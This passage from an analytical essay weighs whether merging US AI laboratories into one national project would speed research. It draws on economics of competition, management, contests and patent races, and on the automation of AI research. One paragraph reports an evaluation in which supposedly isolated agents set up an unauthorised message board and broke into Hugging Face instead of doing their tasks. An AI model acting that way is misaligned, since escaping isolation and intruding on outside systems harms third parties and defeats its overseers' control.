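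This variety was valuable because the experts kept changing their minds about which method was best. In December 1941 they favoured gaseous diffusion and centrifuges. Gaseous diffusion helped produce the material for the Hiroshima bomb, but the project cancelled its centrifuge plant in November 1942. A manager who had backed only centrifuges would have lost a great deal of time.

A merged AI project could also move chips between approaches, which separate laboratories can't do. Suppose it divides them equally among three approaches for six months and then gives them all to the most promising. By Gan's formula, it would finish in 13.9 months, even if it learned nothing useful from the two approaches it dropped. That is only 1.4 months longer than if it gave all its chips to one approach from the start, and about four months faster than the separate laboratories.

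This seems to me the best case for pooling, but it depends on choosing well after six months. If a dead end delays the project by 15 months, the project loses its advantage once the chance of dropping a working approach for one that fails exceeds about 27 percent. Small trials may also be a poor guide. Mertens and colleagues find that company-specific methods matter more for small models than for the largest ones, so the approach that does best in a small trial might not do best at full scale.

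Separate laboratories make such mistakes too, but when one drops an approach, another can still pursue it. In a merged project, the same managers decide for every team, and a team that loses their support can't take its idea to a competitor.

The US Defense Department faced this choice when Lockheed Martin proposed to merge with Northrop Grumman, which would have left two suppliers of military aircraft and electronic systems instead of three. Letina recounts that the department paid for most of the industry's research, so it had little reason to fear that the merger would reduce research spending. It could also have asked the merged company to keep several design teams. It still supported the Justice Department in blocking the merger in 1998, mainly because it feared losing a separate source of ideas.

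## What drives effort inside one organisation, and what automation leaves of it

The calculations for pooled chips assume that a merged project would run its research as well as the separate laboratories did, but it might not. Managers with no domestic competitor can take weeks to approve an experiment, keep a failing project alive to avoid an argument, or promote people for long service. This slack doesn't show up in a count of chips, but it slows the country's progress. Rivals limit it because they can put a badly run company out of business, show its owners what better managers achieve, and hire away its staff.

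### The fear of going under

*Managerial Incentives and Product Market Competition* (Schmidt, 1997) shows that competition affects a manager's effort in two ways. It makes a badly run firm more likely to close, so the manager works harder to keep it open. But it also lowers the firm's profits, and an owner who earns little from an improvement won't pay much to get one. In Schmidt's example, effort can rise as the first competitors join a monopoly, then fall once competition becomes too intense.

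In a hypothetical firm, hard work costs a manager the equivalent of $10,000 and gives a 50% chance of finding a cost saving that nobody would find otherwise. The manager loses $30,000 if the firm closes. Fear of closure therefore offsets part of the $10,000, and the owner has to make up the rest with a bonus.

| Competitors | Chance of closure without the saving | Average bonus needed | Owner's average gain from hard work | Does the owner pay for it? |
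|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | $10,000 | $8,000 | No |
| A few | 40% | $4,000 | $6,000 | Yes |
| Many | 50% | $2,500 | $2,000 | No |

A merged project resembles the first row unless the government makes its own threat. The government can dismiss a director, but it can hardly close the project, because the country would then have no frontier laboratory, and everyone working on the project would know that.

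### Competitors and well-run firms

Bloom and Van Reenen (2007), in *Measuring and Explaining Management Practices across Firms and Countries*, surveyed 732 medium-sized manufacturers in the United States, Britain, France and Germany. They scored each firm from 1 to 5 on 18 practices, such as tracking performance and deciding promotions. The interviews were double-blind and used open questions about what the firm actually did, so that managers could not simply give themselves good marks.

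Bloom and Van Reenen found that firms whose managers reported five or more competitors scored 0.14 points higher on management, on a standardised scale, than similar firms with fewer. They also estimated how management scores relate to productivity. Multiplying the two results gives 0.6 to 3 percent more output from the same workers and capital. The higher figure assumes that competition and family succession affect productivity only through management, which they admit is a very strong assumption.

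The effect looks real but small, at least among firms that already have some competition. Only about 1 percent of the managers, roughly seven, said they had no competitors, far too few to show what happens when the last rival disappears. Bloom and Van Reenen also could not separate the effect of competition from other influences. They argue that this probably makes competition look less important than it is, because good management raises profits and high profits make an industry look less competitive.

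The study could not establish why competitive industries have better managers. Managers there did not work significantly longer hours, though they may have worked more intensely. The study also found weak evidence that competition drives out the worst-run firms. Which explanation is right matters for a merger, because a government could try to use threats or rewards to make a single team work harder, but it can't eliminate the worst-run teams when there is only one.

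Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen (2012), in *Management as a Technology?*, a preliminary paper on more than 8,000 firms in 20 countries, found that firm size is more closely linked to good management where competition is stronger, presumably because customers and investors leave badly run firms. AI laboratories compete for chips and capital in much the same way. In a merged project, managers would have to move chips from weak teams to strong ones themselves, which for some would mean shrinking their own departments.

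Having several laboratories also helps by chance alone. If the quality of management follows a bell curve, the best of three independently run laboratories will on average be 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, while a single project will on average be at the mean. A government could give the merged project to the managers of the best laboratory and keep that advantage at first, but nobody could overtake them if they became worse at the job.

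### Comparisons and outside offers

The owners of a laboratory can't easily tell whether a training run took nine months because the problem was hard or because the managers were slow. They know much more if a competitor did the same thing in six months. Such comparisons make it easier to reward managers for results, since a difficulty that affects the whole industry slows the competitor too.

Some evidence suggests that competition changes how firms pay. The pound's sudden rise in 1996 increased competition in some British industries more than in others. Cuñat (2005), in *How Does Product Market Competition Shape Incentive Contracts?*, used this difference and found that stronger competition tied pay more closely to performance, particularly for executives. The study doesn't show how much faster the executives then worked.

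Staff who can leave put pressure on managers as well. A researcher who can't get chips for a promising experiment can take the idea to a competitor, and a group of OpenAI's staff left to found Anthropic. In a merged project, the same researcher could only go to a university, another industry or a foreign laboratory, and the government might forbid the last of these for security reasons. The project could also pay less because no domestic laboratory would bid against it, and research would slow if talented people left the field as a result.

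### When the Pentagon had fewer suppliers

In 1993 William Perry, then US deputy defense secretary, invited the executives of the Pentagon's main contractors to dinner and urged them to merge, because budgets were falling after the Cold War. OODA Loop's *Department of Defense Acknowledges that Contractor Consolidation has Created a National Security Risk* (2022) reports that, by the Pentagon's later count, the number of aerospace and defence prime contractors fell from 51 to 5.

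In *The impact of industry consolidation on government procurement*, Carril and Duggan (2020) studied Pentagon contracts from 1985 to 2001. The big mergers affected some product markets much more than others, depending on how much each company had been selling there, so they could compare heavily affected markets with the rest. They estimate that a merger of two companies with 10 percent of a market each raises the share of spending awarded without competition, or with a single bidder, by 7 percentage points.

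The same merger raises the share of spending on cost-plus contracts by 5 percentage points. Under a fixed-price contract for $100 million, a supplier that finishes the job for $80 million keeps the other $20 million. Under a cost-plus contract, the government reimburses the supplier's costs and adds a fee, so the supplier has much less reason to cut them. Consolidation therefore weakened both competition for contracts and suppliers' incentive to keep costs down after winning them.

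Yet Carril and Duggan found no significant rise in what the Pentagon paid. Spending in the markets that became more concentrated fell relative to the others, and officials modified or terminated fewer contracts there. The estimated effect on the costs of major weapons programmes was close to zero. Their explanation is that the government is often the only customer, so a supplier that overcharges it has to deal with it again at the next contract.

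This finding suggests that a sole supplier need not become wasteful. But the study measures costs and contract terms, and a project can stay on budget and still be late. The Pentagon also usually had another supplier to turn to. A commentary in War on the Rocks argues that a single prime contractor with no viable competitor can dictate timelines as well as costs. A government that relied on one AI project, and was its only backer, could not punish a delay by withholding money without causing more delay.

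### A foreign rival and a performance contract

A foreign rival could put some of this pressure on a merged project, and in the race models it removes much of the advantage of domestic rivalry. But inside the organisation it is a weaker substitute. A private laboratory that falls behind loses customers and may close, while a national project that falls behind would probably get a bigger budget. Comparison with the foreign rival is also a poor measure of the speed of a project that leads by seven months, since a slow leader can still be ahead. And most American researchers could not realistically move to a foreign laboratory.

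The government could instead pay the project's managers or owners to be quick. The earlier race example gives a rough idea of how well this might work. If its unit of time is a year, three rival teams expect success after five months, while a single owner of all three expects it after almost eighteen months. If the single owner's prize shrank by a third for each year of delay, the expected wait would fall to about ten months.

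A steeper penalty shortens the wait only up to a point, because it also makes the prize smaller. If the prize starts at its original size, the wait is at least about eight months, whatever constant rate it shrinks at. With a penalty of a third a year, the government would need to offer nearly three times the original prize to match the rivals' five months. A government in a hurry could afford this, so a performance contract can recover much of the lost speed, at least in theory.

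Writing the contract would be harder, because both sides would have to agree in advance on what counts as success, and a laboratory that earns its bonus from a test score will focus on raising that score. Private companies tend to prefer cost-plus contracts when costs are hard to predict or quality is hard to observe, according to earlier research cited by Carril and Duggan, and both are true of AI research. Carril and Duggan also found that the Pentagon shifted towards cost-plus contracts as its suppliers became fewer, so strong performance contracts may be least likely where there is only one supplier.

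### Contests between internal teams

A merged project could also let its own teams compete. Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011), in *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*, studied how the number of contestants matters on TopCoder, where programmers compete to write algorithms. They used 645 problems from 2001 to 2007. TopCoder split each problem's contestants into separate virtual rooms, which gave 9,661 contests to compare. Working solutions earned more points the sooner they were submitted, so the scores partly measure speed.

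The number of contestants in a room varied more or less by accident, because they did not divide evenly into rooms of 20 and some who signed up did not appear. Boudreau and colleagues could therefore compare rooms working on the same problem, after adjusting for the contestants' past ratings. Each extra contestant lowered the average score by 4.63 points, from an average of about 283, presumably because people tried less hard when they were less likely to win. The best score in the room hardly changed, because each extra contestant also added a chance of an excellent solution.

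The balance depended on the problem. Some problems were of a familiar type, such as simple mathematics, and had a standard method. Others combined several fields, so it was harder to predict which approach would work.

| Effect of one more competitor | Average score | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Problems from one field | −8.1 | −5.5 |
| Problems combining several fields | −2.3 | +2.2 |

Going from 15 competitors to 20 would raise the best score by about 11 points on the uncertain problems and lower it by about 27 on the standard ones. The right-hand column is the relevant one because the country's date depends on its best result. These figures suggest that internal contests suit open questions better than routine scaling.

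We can't infer an ideal number of AI teams from these figures. Almost every room had between 15 and 20 people, whereas a merged AI project might run two or three teams. An extra programmer also took nothing away from the others, but an extra AI team needs chips that the other teams could use. In some of the theoretical models that Boudreau and colleagues review, the ideal number of contestants is just two.

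The economist Daniel Gross reached a similar conclusion about small numbers of competitors in *Creativity Under Fire* (2020), a study of 122 online logo design contests. Designers with a highly rated entry tended to make small changes to it if no competitor had a similar rating. They were most likely to try something original when they faced one competitor of similar quality. When they faced many strong competitors, they tended to stop submitting designs.

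Money seems to have mattered less on TopCoder than one might expect. Only about a third of the contests had cash prizes, and the company's executives saw little difference in performance without them. Contestants cared about their public ratings, partly because employers such as Google, Microsoft and Facebook used them in hiring. A merged AI project could publish a ranking too, but researchers would value it less if no other employer cared about it.

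Internal contests also conflict with a main purpose of merging, which is to share findings. A team that has to hand over each discovery at once has little to win, but secrecy between teams would bring back the duplicated work. The project could reward teams for findings that others use, but its managers would then have to decide who deserves the credit. The managers could also end the contest whenever one team embarrassed them, a power nobody has over competition between independent companies.

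### How much of the research AI already does

So far this effort has been human. AI systems need no salary or promotion, so if they do most of the research, much of the argument about effort no longer applies.

The leading laboratories report quick progress towards that point. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic said Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code it merged in May. In a post that September on measuring the pace of AI development, it said Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February. People still supervise that work.

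OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It added that "people still set our research priorities". Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

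All of these figures come from companies describing their own products, and Anthropic's own models produced the ratings behind the 26 percent. In a less flattering outside test, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave unpublished research questions to agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. Two cases can't settle how good the systems are, but they fit the companies' own description, in which AI does much of the work and people choose the work and judge the results.

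### Slack in the work and slack in the decisions

Suppose one round of research takes 100 days of work, plus 10 days for managers to decide what to do next. Automation then cuts the work to 10 days, but the managers still take 10 days to decide.

| One round of research | Human researchers | Automated research |
|---|---|---|
| Normal length | 110 days | 20 days |
| If human researchers take a fifth longer | 130 days (+18%) | 20 days (no change) |
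| If managers take twice as long to decide | 120 days (+9%) | 30 days (+50%) |

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate both sides of the argument. Slack among researchers matters a great deal when people do the work but hardly at all when AI does it, so a merged project with lazy staff would lose less than it would today. But slow management goes from a minor cause of delay to the largest, because each day of indecision holds up ten times as much work.

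Automation may weaken another objection to a merged project, that it would be too big to manage. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, model why firms stop growing. In their example, a larger firm can divide its work more finely, but its members have to spend more attention on each other. They rate how well workers coordinate with a number y, and output per worker is highest when the firm has

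1.75 / (1 − y) − 1

workers. At y = 0.75, which they assign to human specialists, the best size is 6. Two balanced firms of six then produce 165.3 units between them, while one firm of twelve produces 158.9, so merging costs about 4 percent. At y = 0.99 the best size would be 174. Above 1 there is no limit, and a bigger firm is always more productive.

Imas and colleagues argue that AI systems could cross that line. Copies of one model are identical, can share their complete working notes and can pursue a common objective, whereas people forget, misunderstand and look after their own careers. All three researchers list Google DeepMind as their affiliation, and they present their own model as scenarios rather than a forecast. If they are right about coordination, the bureaucracy that Hadshar and Davidson expect from a central project would shrink along with the project's human staff.

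Current systems are far from this. Imas and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which teams of AI agents failed 41 to 87 percent of tasks because they misunderstood one another, lost information when passing on work or failed to check results properly. They also cite a September 2026 interview in which OpenAI's Noam Brown attributed less than 10 percent of recent frontier breakthroughs to coordination between agents. Most of the gains came from single agents working for longer.

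Agents also do not always work on what their managers want. In a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents set up an unauthorised message board, and 700 of them broke into the AI company Hugging Face instead of doing their assigned tasks. They were mistaken about how they would be graded. These agents can waste computing power and cause harm, even though they do not slack as people do, and someone has to watch them. OpenAI's pauses in training that summer show that such failures can delay work by weeks.

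### The decisions that remain

People still decide how much computing power goes to research. If researchers and chips contribute equally, cutting the chips used for research by a fifth while keeping the staff reduces research effort by about 11 percent. If the researchers are AIs running on those chips, the same cut reduces effort by the full 20 percent. Progress may slow by less because of diminishing returns. Competition still influences this decision, since a laboratory that serves its customers badly loses revenue and one that does too little research loses its lead. A merged project would set research's share of computing power in a budget negotiation, and a mistake there would affect the whole country's research.

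People also decide which directions to fund, and variety matters more than effort in that decision. In an example from Imas and colleagues, a coder scores 9 for coding and 1 for writing, and a writer scores the reverse. Each alone has a combined competence of 1.8, because the weaker skill holds back the stronger, but a balanced team of both reaches 5. A thousand copies of one model don't produce this gain, because they all have the same weaknesses.

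If AI research were automated, separate laboratories would each use their own models as researchers. A merged project would own all these models and could use them all, separately or in one team. But its managers would be tempted to standardise on whichever model scored best, as Google did when it concentrated its researchers on Gemini. If that model had a blind spot, every automated researcher in the country would share it, and an executive who relied on the model's advice might not notice.

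The third choice is when to train a new model and when to put it to use. Competition has already pushed laboratories to release models sooner and test them for less time. Under automation, the date a new model starts helping to build the next one matters more than its release date. If all other work stopped during the wait, the 60-day minimum that Amodei proposed for this step would lengthen the 110-day round in the table by about half and make the 20-day round four times as long. That deliberate wait might well be worthwhile, but a project that took 60 days because three committees had to sign off would lose as much time without necessarily becoming safer.

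Whether one national project would move faster than rival laboratories depends on how well the few people leading it choose what to research. If they were quick and open-minded, the project would suffer little from the slack that economists worry about, and it would have far more computing power to direct. If they were slow or stubborn, it would send more research in the wrong direction than any single laboratory could, with no domestic competitor to reveal the mistake. Automation would increase both the benefit of good leadership and the harm of bad leadership, so a government that wanted speed would need to care more about who runs the project and who can overrule them than about how hard its staff work.

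The older evidence only partly covers these people. Bloom and Van Reenen mainly measured the practices of middle managers in factories, a layer that AI agents may replace. Cuñat found that competition had its clearest effect on the pay of executives, whose jobs automation changes least.

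## How automated research changes the value of being ahead

Unlike the competitors in the race models of Loury and of Lee and Wilde, AI laboratories can pull ahead of one another, and each can see roughly where the others stand. How hard they work may therefore depend on the gap between them. Automated research could change both the size of that gap and the value of being ahead.

### When everyone can see who leads

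In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983) showed that a tiny head start can end a race. In their model, two firms pursue the same patent, and a firm's chance of success rises with the time it has already spent on research. The prize is large enough to make the research profitable for one firm working alone, but not for two firms that both continue to the end.

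Research loses money at first, when success is unlikely, and becomes more promising with experience. The firm that started earlier is the first to reach the point where continuing is profitable even if its rival never quits. From then on it won't quit, and the rival can expect only losses. The rival can foresee this, so it drops out at the start, even if its chance of winning would have been almost as good as the leader's.

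There is a race again if the laggard has a chance to overtake, as it does when research has several stages. Suppose a patent worth $100 million takes two stages. A firm working on either stage succeeds at random, at an average rate of once a year, and spends $45 million a year. A firm working alone expects to finish in two years with a profit of $10 million. If two firms both kept going until one won the patent, each would lose about $6 million on average.

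But each firm has an even chance of finishing the first stage first, and the other will then quit. That makes entering worth $5 million, so both enter. The first stage takes six months on average, and the winner needs another year to finish alone. The invention therefore takes 18 months, compared with 24 if one firm had dropped out at the start and 15 if neither had quit.

Secrecy can also keep a race going, because if firms learn of each other's progress only after a delay, a firm that is behind can catch up before the leader responds. Fudenberg and colleagues found that as the delay shrinks to zero, a small head start becomes decisive again. But secrecy also leads firms to duplicate work, which Hopenhayn and Squintani (2011), in *Preemption Games with Private Information*, expect mostly in the early stages.

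Laboratories can also slow down without quitting. Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, found that the leader works harder than the follower and that efforts rise as the gap narrows. Grossman and Shapiro (1987), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, found the same pattern in a two-stage race, where both firms step up their research if the follower catches up.

The next table shows how this affects the arrival date by adding a preliminary stage to the earlier race example with running costs.

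| Situation | Leader's rate | Other team's rate | Expected wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two rivals, both in the last stage | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Two rivals, one still in the first stage | 0.47 | 0.25 | 1.64 |
| The laggard has given up | 0.36 | 0 | 2.79 |
| One owner, both teams in the last stage | 0.27 | 0.27 | 1.85 |

In the last row, the owner has passed the leader's first-stage results to the other team, as a merged project could. If the rivals were level in the last stage, a merger makes the wait 2.6 times as long. If one was a stage behind, a merger lengthens the wait by only 13 percent, and if the one behind would have given up anyway, a merger shortens the wait by a third. The effect of a merger on speed therefore depends heavily on how close the laboratories would otherwise have been.

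Economists disagree about whether a leader relaxes as its lead grows. In *Competition, Innovation and the Effect of Knowledge Accumulation* (Steinmetz, 2008), a leader works harder the further ahead it gets, because it wants to avoid competition later. But if research also builds lasting experience, leaders tend to reduce their effort. AI laboratories do carry code, data and know-how from one model to the next, but OpenAI kept improving its models while it was in first place.

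### What a two-month lead is worth

If capability doubles every d months, a laboratory with a lead of m months is 2^(m/d) times as capable as its rival. Faster progress therefore makes the same lead in months a larger gap in capability.

| Capability doubles every | Two-month lead | Seven-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.12 times | 1.5 times |
| 9 months | 1.17 times | 1.7 times |
| 3 months | 1.6 times | 5 times |
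| 1 month | 4 times | 128 times |

A two-month lead is therefore an advantage of 12 percent at the slowest of these rates and fourfold at the fastest. The nine-month row is close to the recent pace of improvement in algorithms. According to Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2, an early language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. The training needed thus halved about every nine months, not counting any growth in the number of chips.

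The table takes the lead in months as given, but automation might change that too. Getting better AI researchers first does not necessarily lengthen the lead. Suppose one laboratory is two months ahead of another, and both have the same number of chips, use them equally well and copy nothing from each other. The laggard then gets equally good AI researchers two months later and stays two months behind.

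Growth in computing power shortens the lead. The trailing laboratory is behind by a fixed amount of research, which it can complete in a quarter of the time once it has four times as many chips. If both laboratories' computing power doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, a two-month lead shrinks to about two weeks after a year. If quadrupling the chips only doubles the pace of research, the lead shrinks to about a month.

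Feedback from AI researchers does change the gap in capability. Its effect depends on an elasticity, the percentage by which research speeds up when the current technology is 1 percent better. The next table holds the number of chips constant and keeps the laggard exactly two months behind.

| Months from now | Leader's advantage, elasticity 0 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 17% | 17% |
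| 6 | 11% | 17% | 33% |
| 10 | 9% | 17% | 100% |

At an elasticity of 0, each month adds the same amount of progress, so a two-month lead matters less and less. At 1, growth is exponential and the advantage stays constant. Above 1, progress keeps speeding up and the leader's advantage in capability grows, although the laggard is never more than two months behind.

### How strong the feedback is

Cunningham and colleagues try to establish whether the laboratories are above or below 1. They add two effects of better algorithms on the pace of further improvement. First, past discoveries can directly make the next one easier or harder to find. Second, better algorithms produce more capable models, which then help to find still better algorithms.

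The strength of that second loop is the product of its two steps. If a 1 percent improvement in algorithms raises capability by 0.5 percent, and a 1 percent rise in capability speeds up research by 0.8 percent, the loop contributes 0.4. A direct effect of 0.3, also an invented number, would bring the total to 0.7. Progress would then slow unless the laboratory kept adding people or chips.

To estimate the real total, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index. Progress would keep accelerating without extra people or chips if each added point on the index made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Their rough estimate is 9 percent since coding agents arrived, though they see evidence that the figure has been rising lately.

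At the recent pace of 14 points a year, a two-month lead amounts to 2.3 points. If each point adds 9 percent, the leader's research is about 22 percent more productive than the laggard's on any given day. At the threshold of 15 percent per point, the advantage would be 39 percent. That is a substantial advantage, but a laggard with 50 percent more chips might make up for it.

The 9 percent relies on engineers' own estimates of how much AI helps them, so it could be much too high or much too low. Cunningham and colleagues also describe bottlenecks that would weaken the loop. For example, if progress depends mainly on chips for experiments, better AI researchers add less, and having the most chips may matter more than having the best model.

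*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) gives another reason why rivals may diverge. In its model, improvements start to amplify themselves once feedback outweighs the growing difficulty of research. This threshold need not correspond to a particular level of capability, because it depends on how a laboratory does its research, including how well improvements carry over into the next system. Two laboratories with equally good models could therefore be on opposite sides of it, and one could cross before anyone saw progress accelerate. That laboratory's lead could then grow in months as well as in capability.

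### Secrecy and copying

A laboratory can use a new model in its own research before anyone outside can use or study it. Between late July and late August 2026, the typical OpenAI researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from roughly $160 to $600, according to a chart that Willison (2026) discusses. His best guess is that employees had gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, they had access about five weeks before outside customers did.

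A five-week lead is modest at today's pace, but if capability doubled every month, it would amount to more than one doubling. Automation also gives a laboratory more reason to delay releasing a model. A model that mainly answers customers' questions earns nothing until its release, but one that does research is useful to the laboratory immediately. Competitors also can't train on its outputs while it stays inside the company.

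Followers have kept up fairly well so far. By Epoch AI's measure, Chinese models, many of them open, were about seven months behind in mid-2026, which matched their average lag since 2023. Progress had sped up since then, so the same lag meant a larger gap in capability.

Automation could help followers too, because an AI researcher that can read a paper and rebuild its method makes imitation easier. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* describes American laboratories as all automating their research at the same time, so they also have less need to copy one another's use of AI researchers. The evidence doesn't yet show that automation is lengthening leads. If automation starts to do so, unreleased models seem a more likely cause than better AI researchers alone, because every leading laboratory will have better AI researchers.

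### A stronger spur, or none

Automation should intensify competition among laboratories that are about equally advanced. Winning is worth more if the winner can sell the work of a large AI workforce, and responding to a rival is easier because a laboratory can move chips from serving customers to research much faster than it can hire scientists. Small leads also matter more. In Gan's formula, doubling the weight of a head start raises the level of danger that three racing laboratories will accept from 8.3 to 15.8 percent a month.

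The same changes discourage a laboratory that is already far behind. If a few months' lead brings most of the profit, a laboratory that is a year behind has little to gain from cutting the gap to six months. It also has to keep paying for ever larger data centres to stay in the race. Once it concludes that it can't overtake the leader, it may do better to rent out its chips or sell the company. If it does, the leader has one less reason to hurry.

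Automation could therefore widen the difference between industries where rivals are level and those where they are not, rather than push all industries in the same direction. The top American laboratories looked much closer to level in 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic and Google overtook each other within weeks or months. Laggards also had reasons to continue that the firms in Fudenberg and colleagues' model lacked. They could sell older AI models, learn from the leader and hope to find a new method, as OpenAI did with reasoning models. 01.AI stopped training the largest models, but xAI continued despite being 11 months behind.

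These conditions could change quickly, so the timing of a merger matters. Merging laboratories while they are level removes competition when it speeds up research most. If one has already pulled ahead, a merger gives up little competition and moves the others' chips to the laboratory that can use them best. But the government would then be strengthening a company that already had no serious domestic competitor.

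### Taking risks when ahead or behind

A lab that is behind and can't afford more research may still try to catch up by cutting corners on safety. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, studied this with 338 participants recruited online. Each played a company racing one other company. In every round, each company chose Safe development, which moved it one step forward, or Unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff.

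The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each further round. Whoever had gone furthest won 100 points, and tied players shared them. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose with the share of Unsafe choices, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two main predictions, and the data supported neither. Participants were no more cautious when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent (the 10 percent group was added later). Their general willingness to take risks, measured with a separate task, did not predict their choices either.

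The finding in the title comes from exploratory analysis, which the researchers did after seeing these results. The clearest pattern was that participants imitated their opponents. Among participants who were level with their opponent and had just played Safe, an Unsafe move by the opponent raised their odds of playing Unsafe next by 80 to 90 percent.

Position had a weaker effect. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of a lead lowered the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter in one version of the analysis, but this result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and in the other version it was not significant (p = 0.113). The direction of the effect reversed for participants who had just played Unsafe against a Safe opponent.

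The rules could simply explain any effect of falling behind. Only winners and tied players could suffer a setback, so someone who expected to lose had nothing to fear from playing Unsafe. Real laboratories don't have that protection, because a dangerous model can harm a company in third place too. Unsafe development was also free, unlike the research in the earlier experiment by Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues, where laggards invested less. The two results are compatible, because people who fall behind may spend less on research and still be willing to choose unsafe development.

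If AI systems made such decisions, they might not behave like these participants. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the same game and found that they responded differently to being ahead or behind. A model could recall the rules well and still lose track of the race or miscalculate payoffs, so the models' choices may be weak evidence about strategy.

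### How far rivals go before they stop

Drew Fudenberg, who co-wrote the 1983 paper on head starts, returned to the subject of races in *Racing to Ruin* (2026), written with Andrew Koh. In their model, two firms advance at the same fixed speed until each decides to stop for good. Going further raises a firm's profits at its rival's expense, but it also risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits. The risk depends on how far the leader has gone and lasts only while at least one firm is still developing.

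A firm should keep advancing as long as another small step would raise its profits by a larger percentage than the chance of disaster it adds. Rivals that are level have more reason to continue because each step also takes business from the other. With one set of values from the paper, a firm whose rival never advances stops after 1.9 units of progress, while two active rivals stop between 1.9 and 3.5.

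In this model, rivalry determines whether any firm reaches the more dangerous capabilities above 1.9, but it doesn't bring forward any capability below that level, since every firm moves at the same speed until it stops. When small leads bring large profits, the upper limit rises, as expected with a stronger incentive. But a firm that is well behind then gains little from another step, so one firm may stop early while the other continues alone for a while.

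These limits hold only if each firm knows immediately when the other stops. If firms find out slowly enough, both may race until disaster, because a firm that stops can't count on its rival to follow in time. Every equilibrium (a situation in which neither firm gains by changing its plans) can also end in disaster if each firm thinks its rival is very likely the kind that will never stop.

Faster news about whether a rival has stopped can even make things worse, unless the delay becomes short enough. In one of the paper's examples, a continuing race would lead to disaster after a year on average, and each firm thinks there is only an 8 percent chance that its rival is willing to stop. The two can still stop together on an agreed date if news takes more than about 28 months to arrive. With faster news, each is tempted to keep going until it can confirm that the other has stopped, so the agreement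 fails. Stopping first and waiting for the rival to follow becomes worthwhile only when the delay falls below about seven months.

### When rivals can slow down and start again

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let the firms slow down, pause and resume development. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and disaster becomes possible only when the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety research. Firms can race at full speed or "pace", which means advancing together no faster than safety research. A firm that is behind races to catch up, while the leader may pause and wait. Laggards don't give up in this model because development has no direct cost.

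Whether racing or pacing is possible depends on the danger of racing, measured as the chance of disaster per unit of time. Let g be the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed, α the rate at which a firm's profits grow with its own progress, and β the rate at which they fall with its rival's. If the danger is below (1 − g)(α − β), pacing can't last. If it is above (1 − g)α, racing at all times is not an equilibrium. Between these two values, both outcomes are possible.

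In one example, α is 2, β is 1 and safety research moves at half the firms' top speed, which puts the two danger thresholds at 0.5 and 1. At a danger of 0.9, two evenly matched firms are worth 16 percent more if they both pace than if they both race. But a firm with a small lead would lose 1.5 percent by slowing down if its rival never did. If safety research moved at nine tenths of top speed, the thresholds would fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so restraint would become possible at much lower levels of danger.

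Pacing in the first case doubles the time to every later capability, and the firms do it without merging. So when rivals agree that the danger is high and expect each other to respond, they don't always move faster than a single project would.

Hidden models make pacing harder to sustain, because a firm whose progress becomes visible only when it releases a model can race in secret until then. With a six-month delay and safety research at half of top speed, it would gain a lead equal to three months of full-speed work before its rival noticed. By the paper's formula, with the values above and a constant danger, lowering the danger from 0.9 to 0.6 cuts the longest delay under which pacing can last by about 86 percent. Firms therefore need the fastest information when the danger is only moderate. Above the upper threshold, pacing can last under any delay.

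Automated research makes the same delay before a model's release more serious, because a laboratory can achieve more in six hidden months. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working within each company could report on models before release. A merger would deal with the problem among American laboratories, because one management could see all their internal models, but it would not reveal a foreign rival's unreleased models.
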